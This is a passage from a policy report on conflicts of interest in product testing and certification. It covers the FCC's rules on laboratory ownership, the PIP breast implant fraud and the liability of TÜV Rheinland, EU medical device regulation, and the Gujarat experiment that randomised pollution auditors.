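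At stage 1, engineers from the certifier's laboratory run the tests with the manufacturer's equipment. At stage 2, the manufacturer's engineers run the tests while someone from the certifier's laboratory watches. At stages 3 and 4, the manufacturer's engineers do most of the testing unobserved, and the certifier relies on assessing the facility, reviewing the records and watching some of the tests. The certifier remains responsible for the certificate at every stage.

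Each step saves travel and waiting time but gives up some control. An engineer who tests a power supply can notice an odd smell and investigate. An observer can still see whether the manufacturer skips a test or misreads a meter. A reviewer who has only the records depends on the honesty of whoever wrote them. Even at stage 1, a manufacturer that picks the sample may have tested twenty beforehand and supplied the best one.

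Unlike an accreditation body's assessor witnessing a certifier's work, the observer works for a certifier that the manufacturer can replace, so the certifier may lose a customer if the observer insists on repeating a test. Supervision of this kind therefore works best against careless testing, and less well where the manufacturer and the certifier both want a quick pass.

Since 2008, US law has required third-party testing of children's products such as toys and cots, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, may accept a laboratory that a manufacturer owns if the laboratory is "firewalled". The Commission applies the firewall conditions once a manufacturer holds 10% of the laboratory. It must find that using the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent one. The laboratory must have procedures that shield its results from the manufacturer's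 influence, and it must report any attempt at influence to the Commission immediately. Employees must also be able to report pressure to the Commission confidentially. These conditions are stricter than ISO/IEC 17025 in one important respect, because a tester under pressure can take the complaint outside the company.

### The FCC's rule on who may own a laboratory

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also uses a 10% threshold, but for a different purpose. It authorises devices that emit radio waves, such as phones and routers. For many of them, a laboratory measures the device, then a private certifier reviews the results and decides whether to approve it. In May 2025 the FCC adopted a rule, set out in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), that bars any laboratory, certifier or laboratory accreditation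 body that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs.

The FCC's prohibited entities include the governments that the US Department of Commerce classes as foreign adversaries, among them China and Russia, and companies on several federal lists, such as lists of Chinese military companies. The FCC treats a laboratory as owned by a prohibited entity if the entity holds 10% or more of its shares or votes, less than the majority stake that counts as control under ISO/IEC 17065. The FCC can also disqualify a laboratory over a smaller stake if the entity controls or directs the laboratory in some other way.

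The FCC gave laboratories and certifiers 30 days from the date the requirement took effect to certify that no prohibited entity owned or controlled them, and 90 days to report every holding of 5% or more, whether or not the holder was a prohibited entity. A body that fails to answer, or answers falsely, loses its recognition. The FCC estimates that the paperwork will cost at most $800,000 a year for all 706 recognised bodies combined, according to Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025).

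The reporting duty caused one practical problem, which Garmin raised in a petition. Laboratories and certifiers had to report a change in their ownership within 30 days of the change taking effect. But a listed company that owns a laboratory or certifier may not learn who has bought 5% of its shares until the buyer files a securities disclosure. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), an industry group, supported the petition and asked for the same relief for listed companies in countries that have mutual recognition agreements with the United States. In its April 2026 order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), the FCC agreed that the 30 days should run from actual knowledge of the change, but only for US listed companies.

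#### Withdrawals and the wider ban

By the end of April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost their recognition or failed to obtain or renew it, according to the FCC. Several belonged to Chinese state institutes. Others, such as UL-CCIC and TUV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo), were joint ventures between Western certifiers and CCIC, a Chinese state-owned inspection group. Partnership with a well-known certifier did not exempt a laboratory if its other partner was a prohibited entity.

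The April order also requires laboratories and certifiers to disclose how many people do their testing and certification work and where those people are located. The Commission reasoned that a government can put pressure on anyone within its jurisdiction, regardless of who owns their employer. It also ordered its staff to set up a confidential channel for reporting violations, after the Department of Justice warned that people in the industry might fear commercial reprisals.

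In October 2026 the Commission voted unanimously to extend the ban, which had been based on ownership, to all laboratories in China (Neenan, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, 2026). The extended ban covers every country that denies US laboratories reciprocal treatment and takes effect in December 2028 (The Express Tribune, *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, 2026). Laboratories in China tested 82% of devices in 2025, and those in the United States tested about 4%. The industry has a little over two years to adjust, less than the minimum of three years that the Consumer Technology Association had requested in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026).

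#### National security and commercial independence

The FCC's rule depends on who owns a laboratory, whereas a rule on commercial independence depends on whether the owner gains from the result. A laboratory can therefore satisfy one rule and fail the other, although the Commission uses the word "impartiality" for its own. New H3C, a Chinese maker of network equipment, had a laboratory that is now on the list of 23. Garmin's laboratory also belongs to a manufacturer and tests that manufacturer's products, yet Garmin needed only a small change to a reporting deadline. The ban on laboratories in China will exclude even those owned by American companies.

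In the same proceeding, the Commission asked whether to bar certifiers from reviewing tests by a laboratory with the same owner. In April 2026 it decided not to adopt this rule for the time being, but kept the question open. It also decided not to require accredited laboratories for the many devices that suppliers may approve by their own declaration.

The two aims overlap in places. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chair, said in 2025 that it would be unwise to trust a laboratory like Huawei's to certify that it is not approving banned equipment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Votes to Block Foreign-Controlled ‘Bad Labs’*. Huawei makes some of that equipment, so it has an ordinary self-interest in seeing it approved. The FCC also cites the Department of Justice's warning that a compromised laboratory could manipulate results. But its other main worry, that laboratories see confidential designs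 before a product goes on sale, has little to do with bias, because an impartial tester could still pass the designs to a foreign government.

The Commission therefore did not consider accreditation sufficient. A Chinese industry association argued that the ISO standards were enough and that the system had worked without any security incident. The Commission replied that the standards should be "a floor, not a ceiling", and described its measures as proactive. It also rejected a proposal from the testing industry to rely on disclosure alone.

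### The case for and against in-house testing

Manufacturers test in-house mainly because their engineers know the product, and because the companies may own equipment that few outside laboratories have, can use prototypes and internal records, and don't have to wait for a slot elsewhere. The argument about access also comes up when AI developers use their own test teams. The Consumer Technology Association says that suppliers often manage testing and certification inside their factories, and that moving this work would require new staff, shipping and import procedures. It expects the move to raise prices and delay launches. The claim is plausible, but the association represents the companies that would have to pay, and it gives no figures.

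Secrecy is another possible advantage, because a manufacturer with an in-house laboratory does not have to show an unreleased product to outsiders. The FCC's 2026 order mentions that Apple executives were stunned in 2018 by how quickly Chinese competitors had imitated the iPhone X. This is weak evidence that laboratories leak designs, because the imitations followed the phone's release, when competitors could have bought one.

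The first argument against in-house testing is that the testers work for the manufacturer. The company may not have to tell them to falsify anything, because they know when the product is due to ship and what a failure would cost. Separate reporting lines help, but they eventually meet, usually at a chief executive who wants the product on sale.

Some evidence from other industries supports this worry. The US aviation regulator allows selected Boeing employees to approve parts of aircraft designs on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX. In Japan, an independent committee reported in December 2023 that it had found 174 irregularities in the carmaker Daihatsu's safety tests, affecting 64 models. In some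 crash tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's sensors. The committee put much of the blame on very tight development schedules, so the demand for speed, which is a reason to test in-house, also put pressure on staff.

These cases show that in-house testers can come under serious pressure and that some give in to it, but not that outside laboratories would have done better. Commercial laboratories also have to meet their clients' deadlines. To find out which does better, researchers would need to compare similar products tested in-house and outside, and have someone else check both groups later.

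The FCC's system already produces some of the necessary data. Certifiers have to retest a sample of the product types they have approved, and the Commission has ordered its staff to revise the procedures and to publish significant failures. The original test reports are mostly public and name the laboratory, so a researcher could roughly compare failure rates for in-house and outside laboratories. The main weakness is that a certifier may request the sample from the manufacturer, which can choose a good unit. Retests would be a much better check if certifiers bought the devices in shops.

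## The PIP breast implants and the stricter rules for medical device certifiers

The EU's independence rules are stricter for certifiers of medical devices than for certifiers of boilers, largely because of a fraud by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker near Toulon. PIP sold implants around the world for almost two decades, and for much of that time it filled them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company.

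### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

PIP used a procedure called full quality assurance, under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices. PIP documented its production methods and controls, and TÜV Rheinland audited this quality system and periodically checked whether PIP was following it. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, so TÜV Rheinland also had to examine a file on the implants' design.

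The certification process did not require anyone to cut open an implant. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice, and never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the devices. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told the police that he had ordered his staff to hide the unapproved gel from the auditors.

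The fraud came to light because French surgeons reported that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010, inspectors from the national medicines regulator went to the factory, found the unapproved silicone and took the implants off the market. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France and 47,000 in the UK. An expert group for the English health service concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as others, though it found no evidence of a long-term danger to health. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

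### Schmitt and the duty to look

PIP was insolvent, so many of the women sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000, arguing that if TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP was not using approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the 1993 directive required of a notified body.

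The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually known as *Schmitt*, held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. Under the directive, it only "may" pay unannounced visits and may then carry out tests. But a notified body had to be alert, and if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate could stand.

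The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that a notified body takes part in certification to protect the people who end up using the device. A German appeal court had held that certification only helps a manufacturer meet the conditions for selling its product and is not meant to protect patients. The Court of Justice's ruling did not establish that patients could sue. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance but contained no rules on compensation, so the Court left the conditions of liability to national law.

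Under the *Schmitt* test, a certifier must act on evidence but has no general duty to look for it, so one that examines less will have fewer occasions to act. PIP's invoices could have alerted TÜV Rheinland, but only if it had already chosen to read them. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* discusses the judgment's implications for certification in EU law generally as well as for medical devices.

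#### Different results in Germany and France

In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found no sign that TÜV Rheinland had ignored evidence. In February 2020, however, the same court held in another PIP case that the German rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, so a certifier that breaches them can be liable. It sent that case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg. A German patient can therefore sue a notified body in principle, but still has to prove a breach.

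The French cases took longer and ended against TÜV Rheinland. In the first, a court held the company liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that ruling in October 2018. Reuters reported that the court considered checking the implants to be part of TÜV Rheinland's obligations. The company said afterwards that PIP's fraud had been "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018). The case went to an appeal court in Paris, which in May 2021 upheld the finding of negligence in a claim by 2,700 women (*Thousands of breast implant victims will get payouts after court ruling*).

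In a second, larger case, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland in 2017 to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 women in 14 countries (Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*). The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence, which had cleared the company in 2015, ruled against it in February 2021 in favour of more than 13,000 women. The court's reasoning was close to Schmitt's argument about the invoices. It said that PIP had only one authorised supplier of gel and obviously bought too little from it for the number of implants it made (DW's *PIP breast implants*, 2021).

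The Court of Cassation returned to the PIP cases in January and June 2024. As Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) summarise the position in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the certifier can be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or ones prompted by the facts, which could have revealed the defect.

French and German courts applied the same directive to the same certifier and the same eight visits, and reached different results. The French courts seem to have reasoned that a diligent auditor of a quality system would have come across the glaring mismatch in the purchasing figures anyway. This is a sensible reading, since knowing what goes into a product is a large part of controlling its quality. But it stretches the Court of Justice's statement that there was no general duty to examine the records.

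### Conflict of interest or narrow duty?

TÜV Rheinland may have missed the fraud because it was reluctant to scrutinize a paying client, or because the law required it to check the wrong things.

The record supports the second explanation much better. Nearly everything that TÜV Rheinland failed to do was optional under the directive. The judgments describe no suppressed warnings or softened findings, which one might expect if it had been lenient to keep PIP's business. The courts faulted it for carelessness, not collusion. TÜV Rheinland is also a very large company, and the fees from a firm as small as PIP cannot have mattered much to it. A government-paid auditor who announced each visit and did not inspect the invoices or the implants would probably have missed the gel too.

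However, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which did not depend on PIP for business, inspected the factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about serious failings in how it made its saline implants. The inspection did not uncover the silicone fraud, but it suggests that a stricter inspector could find many faults at the factory.

Clients' freedom to choose their certifier may also help explain why the optional power to make unannounced visits went unused for ten years. Such visits cost money and annoy clients, so a certifier that started making them when its competitors did not would have given its clients a reason to leave. This conflict of interest would exist across the whole market, without any special relationship between PIP and TÜV Rheinland. In a 2013 recommendation that set benchmarks for unannounced audits, the European Commission noted that notified bodies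 differed in how they interpreted the rules and how they behaved. This gives the explanation some indirect support, but vague rules alone could have led to the same differences.

Cutting every tie between TÜV Rheinland and PIP would have done little good if the auditors had still announced their visits. Requiring the auditors to compare the gel PIP bought with the implants it made would probably have exposed the fraud, even with PIP still paying TÜV Rheinland.

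### The fictitious hip

Better evidence of a conflict of interest came in 2012, two years after PIP closed, when the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a metal-on-metal hip replacement and tried to get it certified. They modelled it on a real implant that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. Reporters posing as representatives of a Chinese company presented the hip to 14 of the EU's 78 notified bodies, in five countries, and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

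The reporters were testing whether a manufacturer could shop around for a lenient certifier, since one certificate allows a device to be sold throughout the EU. The search can extend beyond Europe. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in a Seoul office block where the reporters discussed a European licence for their hip implant.

Some certifiers competed for business in ways that should worry patients. Two in Turkey, which takes part in the EU system for medical devices, said they would loosen their requirements to speed up approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The article also describes sales pitches from EVPU, a Slovak body, and ITC, a Czech one. EVPU declined to comment, and ITC replied that it complied with the law. SGS, a large Swiss group, said its technical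 review would have caught the problems with an all-metal hip and that the hip would never have received a CE marking.

The investigation's main weakness, which SGS's reply points to, is that it mostly recorded what certifiers said while trying to win a client. Salespeople may promise a smooth process that the engineers then refuse to deliver. The hip did not exist, so the reporters could not take it through a factory audit to a finished certificate. The investigation shows that some notified bodies advertised leniency to a stranger and that a manufacturer could find them with a few phone calls and visits, but it does not show how often unsafe devices were certified.

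Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, went further, citing the fake hip as evidence that conflicts of interest make notified bodies unfit to approve high-risk devices. The obvious alternative is the American system, in which a public agency, the FDA, decides. Cohen (2012), in *Notified bodies*, contrasts the FDA's role with the EU's reliance on certifiers. The FDA also charges fees, but manufacturers cannot take their applications to a rival agency. EU legislators kept the notified bodies but tightened the rules for them.

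### What Regulation (EU) 2017/745 changed

The Medical Device Regulation replaced the 1993 directive and began to apply in May 2021. Its rules for notified bodies follow the general template of Article R17 but are stricter in several respects.

#### Independence

Annex VII of the Regulation bans a notified body from offering consultancy to a manufacturer, its suppliers or its competitors on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of the devices or processes under assessment, and from having links to any organisation that does. For medical devices, this largely settles the question raised by the boiler certifier whose sister company had redesigned the safety cut-off. Two companies with the same owner are most naturally read as "linked", so separate offices and managers would not be enough to comply.

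The rule on former consultants is also stricter than in ISO/IEC 17065, which leaves the cooling-off period largely to the certifier. Annex VII bars anyone who worked for a manufacturer, or advised it on medical devices, from taking part in assessing that company or others in its group for three years. The bar covers audits, testing and the final decision. Top managers must publish declarations of their interests, and the ban on pay that depends on results also applies to subcontractors. Certifiers may still offer general training courses that are not tailored to one client.

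#### Shopping for a certifier

The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body, but the Regulation is meant to make it harder to play one off against another. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, which helps small companies compare prices, though the Regulation does not set the fees. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. When it applies, it must disclose any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before a decision. If a manufacturer withdraws an application before a decision, the notified body must inform the others.

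The last duty fills a gap in the general rules, which let a manufacturer who expects a refusal leave before the certifier puts it in writing. But notified bodies were supposed to share this information through an EU database, which became mandatory for certificates only in May 2026, five years after the Regulation began to apply.

The ban on parallel applications also doesn't cover requests for quotations, which is what the reporters made in 2012. A manufacturer may still approach as many notified bodies as it likes. It can describe its device to ten of them, listen to how each one talks about the clinical evidence, and apply only to the most lenient. No withdrawal appears in any database, because it never applied to the others. Authorities could catch some of this by sending in fake customers, as the journalists did.

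#### Visits and tests

Some of the most useful changes concern what the notified body must check, and several seem to respond directly to PIP. The notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years, it must make an unannounced visit and then test a sample of the devices or take samples from the market. For devices in the highest risk class, it must also check essential materials and, where appropriate, whether the quantities the manufacturer bought or made match those in the finished products. Schmitt said that comparing these quantities would have exposed PIP.

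One unannounced visit every five years is infrequent, and would have meant only two or three over the period of TÜV Rheinland's eight visits to PIP. The comparison of quantities may be the stronger safeguard, because auditors can make it during an ordinary audit and it is hard to defeat by hiding drums. PIP would also have had to forge purchase records that matched its supplier's.

As a general rule, a lead auditor may not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. This limits how familiar the auditor and manufacturer become, but each new lead auditor has to learn how the factory works and may be easier to mislead until then.

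#### Joint assessments

A lenient national authority can undermine all these rules, so the Regulation involves other countries in supervision. When a certifier applies to become a notified body, a team normally of three experts joins the national authority in assessing it. One expert comes from the Commission and the other two from member states other than the applicant's own. A similar team joins the full reassessments that follow about every five years. The national authority still makes the designation, but it has to respond to the team's findings. If a member state fails to deal with an unfit notified body, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself, which it cannot do under the 2008 template.

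### Fewer certifiers and longer queues

The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from 78 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017, after joint assessments began in 2013 under an earlier regulation. The remaining bodies then had to apply again under the new Regulation, and only about 20 had succeeded when it took effect in May 2021. TÜV Rheinland was among the early ones to qualify. By 2025 the number had risen to about 50.

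Some lenient certifiers have probably gone, but others may have left because they were too small to afford the specialists whom the Regulation requires, and British bodies lost their status when the UK left the EU's single market. The count doesn't show whether devices are safer. That would require comparing how often similar devices fail after certification under the old and new rules.

The shortage of certifiers caused its own problems. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new Regulation and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to figures the Commission gave health ministers that December. In explaining its proposed reform, the European Commission (2025) says that limited certification capacity and manufacturers' lack of preparation created a risk that critical devices would disappear from the market. The EU therefore extended the transition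 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. Many devices can stay on sale with certificates from the old regime until then.

The independence rules are unlikely to be the main cause. The Regulation also demanded much more evidence for both existing and new devices, so the whole industry had to return to its certifiers at once. The three-year bar on former consultants and employees reduces the number of people who can assess a given company, but those it excludes can still assess other companies.

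A queue for certification may make certifiers slightly more independent. A certifier with a two-year waiting list has no reason to fear losing a client, and the client may have nowhere else to go. This effect lasts only as long as the shortage of certifiers, and a shortage would be a bad way to protect patients because they also need the devices.

### The revision proposed in 2025

In December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the rules for medical devices and reduce their cost. It would also change how the AI Act applies to such devices. European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists competitiveness among the proposal's aims. According to *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notified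 bodies would carry out unannounced audits only "for cause". They would also do routine surveillance audits less often, and more of them remotely.

Limiting unannounced audits to cases with a cause would bring back much of the weakness of *Schmitt*. TÜV Rheinland could have said for years that it had no cause to visit PIP without warning, because its announced visits had revealed nothing. Remote audits would be even easier to stage, since the manufacturer decides where to point the camera. The case for the change is that most manufacturers are honest and each surprise visit takes time from scarce auditors. That would justify fewer random visits to makers of low-risk devices, but it is a weak argument for ending such visits to makers of implants.

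Annual monitoring with joint assessment teams would replace the five-yearly cycle for supervising notified bodies, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. But the proposal would also have notified bodies monitor manufacturers less closely. Closer supervision of the notified bodies can't fully make up for that, because a joint team that reads a notified body's files will see only what that body recorded.

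In its July 2026 press release *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband attacked the near-abolition of unannounced audits. The association has an obvious interest in audits, but patients' organisations have concerns too. In the same month, the International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026) called for patient safety to remain at the core of the reform.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU (2026) said in a June 2026 progress report that member states supported the proposal's aims but needed more work to reach a common position. The unresolved issues included the finances of notified bodies, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 (Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*).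 The TÜV-Verband complained the same day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety.

#### Where dialogue ends and consultancy begins

The proposal would also formalise "structured dialogue" between manufacturers and notified bodies throughout the assessment, which both sides want. Team-NB (2025), the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, joined other notified bodies in publishing a reform plan, and early dialogue was one of its six topics. Manufacturers complain that they can spend years on a clinical study and learn only afterwards that it was the wrong one.

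The independence rules in Annex VII already leave notified bodies and applicants free to exchange technical information and regulatory guidance. In 2022 the group of national authorities that coordinates the system encouraged structured dialogue before and during assessments, and said this did not count as consultancy. Morgan Lewis says that notified bodies have so far been unable to advise companies that had questions, which fairly describes how cautious many of them became but overstates what the law forbids.

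The difficulty is to say when guidance becomes advice. The test for training courses, that they must not be tailored to one client, is no help, because a dialogue about a particular device is always tailored. A more workable test is whether the notified body is explaining what the law requires or deciding how the manufacturer should meet it. Suppose a company is planning a clinical study of a new breast implant:

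| The company asks | The notified body's answer | Guidance or consultancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Do we need clinical data of our own? | Yes, and here is the rule | Guidance |
| Is two years of follow-up enough? | No, because most ruptures happen later | Guidance, since it applies the rule to the company's own plan |
| How long would be enough? | Studies that we accepted ran for ten years | Borderline |
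| Can you draft the study plan? | Yes | Consultancy |

The third question is the hard one. Refusing to answer would be unhelpful, and the company could get the same information by asking about a study of three years, then four, then five. But by the end of that conversation, the notified body has more or less chosen the study's length. If the results later look doubtful, its reviewers will have to criticise a plan their own colleagues accepted, which is the self-review threat that the ban on consultancy was meant to prevent.

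The notified body could reduce this risk by keeping a written record of each dialogue and showing it to the joint assessment teams. It could also assign the dialogue and the review of the evidence to different people, and publish its general answers so that every manufacturer gets the same ones. It should make clear that accepting a plan does not commit it to accepting the results.

The dialogue could also give manufacturers a new way to shop around. If it can begin before a formal application, a company could hold early talks with several notified bodies and apply to the one that gave the most encouraging answers. Requiring companies to disclose earlier dialogues, as they must already disclose withdrawn applications, would make this harder.

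The proposal could also add to the pressure on certifiers by making the authority responsible for notified bodies a kind of ombudsperson in their disputes with manufacturers. A company that thinks its certifier is too slow or too strict could complain to the certifier's supervisor. This is reasonable when the certifier is wrong, but nearly all the complaints will be about delay or strictness, because manufacturers have little reason to report that a certifier was too lenient.

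## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

It is hard to tell from ordinary cases how much harm it does to let clients choose and pay their certifiers. After the PIP scandal, nobody could rerun the audits with an assessor that the manufacturer had not picked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that came close to this, with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the four economists took the choice of auditor away from about half of a group of factories, left it with the rest, and had engineers measure the pollution again.

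### Auditors whose fees did not cover the work

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because the regulator's inspections were not controlling pollution. Each factory with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm every year. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gas, and reported to the factory and the regulator.

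As safeguards, the scheme limited each audit team to 15 factories a year and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator recertified the teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Auditors also charged so little that many were probably not taking all the samples. A proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said that 10,000 to 15,000 could buy a report.

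### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and kept the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per factory, which covered the work and left a small profit. Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. The auditors knew how likely a back-check was, but not which factories the colleges would visit. The colleges did not audit factories of this class, so they were not competing with the auditors for work.

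In the second year, the researchers added pay for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old rules. Nobody had told the auditors this could happen, so the comparison shows what they reported when they expected no check.

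### False readings and pollution

The limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Some chimneys were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, presumably because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than measuring.

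Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit, but only 56% were within it in the back-checks. The net share of readings falsely reported as within the limit was therefore about 29%. Under the new rules, it was about 5%.

The 29% may be somewhat too high, because auditors made appointments and the colleges did not. A factory could have switched on its filters for the auditor's visit, so the auditor's low reading would have been accurate. But this does not explain why so many readings were just below the limit. It can also hardly explain the difference between the two groups, since factories in both knew when the auditor was coming.

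In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how firms reported, rather than just attracting more honest auditors. In Gujarat, a firm's impartiality depended heavily on the terms on which it worked for a particular client, whereas accreditation and designation treat impartiality largely as a quality that a certifier either has or lacks.

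Factories also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty factories also affected the average, and when the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

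The dirtiest factories did most of the cleaning up, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

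### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking away the factories' choice, how much from the central pool and how much from the back-checks.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution under the new rules had been drifting down during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers did not randomise it, and other things changed at the same time. They reassigned auditors at the start of each year, and they used the first year's readings to show each auditor how the accuracy scoring would work. An auditor who was new to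 a factory, or who had just seen a poor score, might have reported higher readings even without a bonus.

Back-checks may also work by themselves. When the colleges began checking factories under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at those factories. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They also warn that the results might fade over more than two years, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

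### When leniency pays

A simple calculation helps to explain why the changes might need each other. An auditor who cares only about money will be lenient when:

extra chance of being rehired × value of future fees > chance of a back-check × loss if caught

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Rules | Extra chance of being rehired | Value of future fees | Gain from leniency | Chance of a back-check | Loss if caught | Expected loss |
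|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 40% | $1,000 | $400 | 1% | $1,500 | $15 |
| Random assignment only | 0% | $1,000 | $0 | 1% | $1,500 | $15 |
| Higher, fixed fee from a pool only | 40% | $2,000 | $800 | 1% | $1,500 | $15 |
| Back-checks only | 40% | $1,000 | $400 | 20% | $1,500 | $300 |
| Pay for accuracy only | 40% | $1,000 | $400 | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
| All four | 0% | $2,000 | $0 | 20% | $2,000 | $400 |

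Random assignment eliminates the extra chance of being rehired, because the factory no longer chooses the auditor. Back-checks raise the chance of getting caught, and pay for accuracy raises the loss if caught. With these numbers, back-checks alone are not quite enough, but they would be if the loss were above $2,000.

Unlike the other changes, the central pool would make leniency more tempting if factories still chose their auditors, because its higher fee makes future work more valuable. The auditor would also have more to lose if the regulator struck it off, but with a 1% chance of a back-check, this would deter little leniency. The pool does stop a factory from withholding the current fee until it likes the report, an advantage the formula leaves out.

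Under random assignment alone, an auditor earns only $15 more by reporting honestly, so a factory could make false reporting more profitable with a bribe of $16. With all four changes, the bribe would have to exceed $400.

The formula assumes that a back-check always exposes a false reading. If it exposes only half of them, the expected loss halves as well.

### What India adopted

Gujarat has since adopted part of the package. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the study, reports that the regulator approved the reforms in 2012 but had to wait for the High Court. In January 2015 it introduced random assignment and fixed fees. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials have a say. But by 2019 the on-site back-checks had not begun, and officials were reading the audit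 reports themselves. No official gave 3ie a reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have played a part.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has issued similar national rules. They require auditors to be assigned at random, ban them from checking their own earlier work and leave fees to later guidelines. The agency in charge must monitor the auditors' performance, but the provision does not mention repeat measurements. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among the auditors' tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

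Gujarat's version is much better than the old system if auditors' only motive is to be rehired. It is weaker against auditors who take bribes or skip sampling to save money, because neither motive depends on who chose the auditor.

### Vehicle testing in New York

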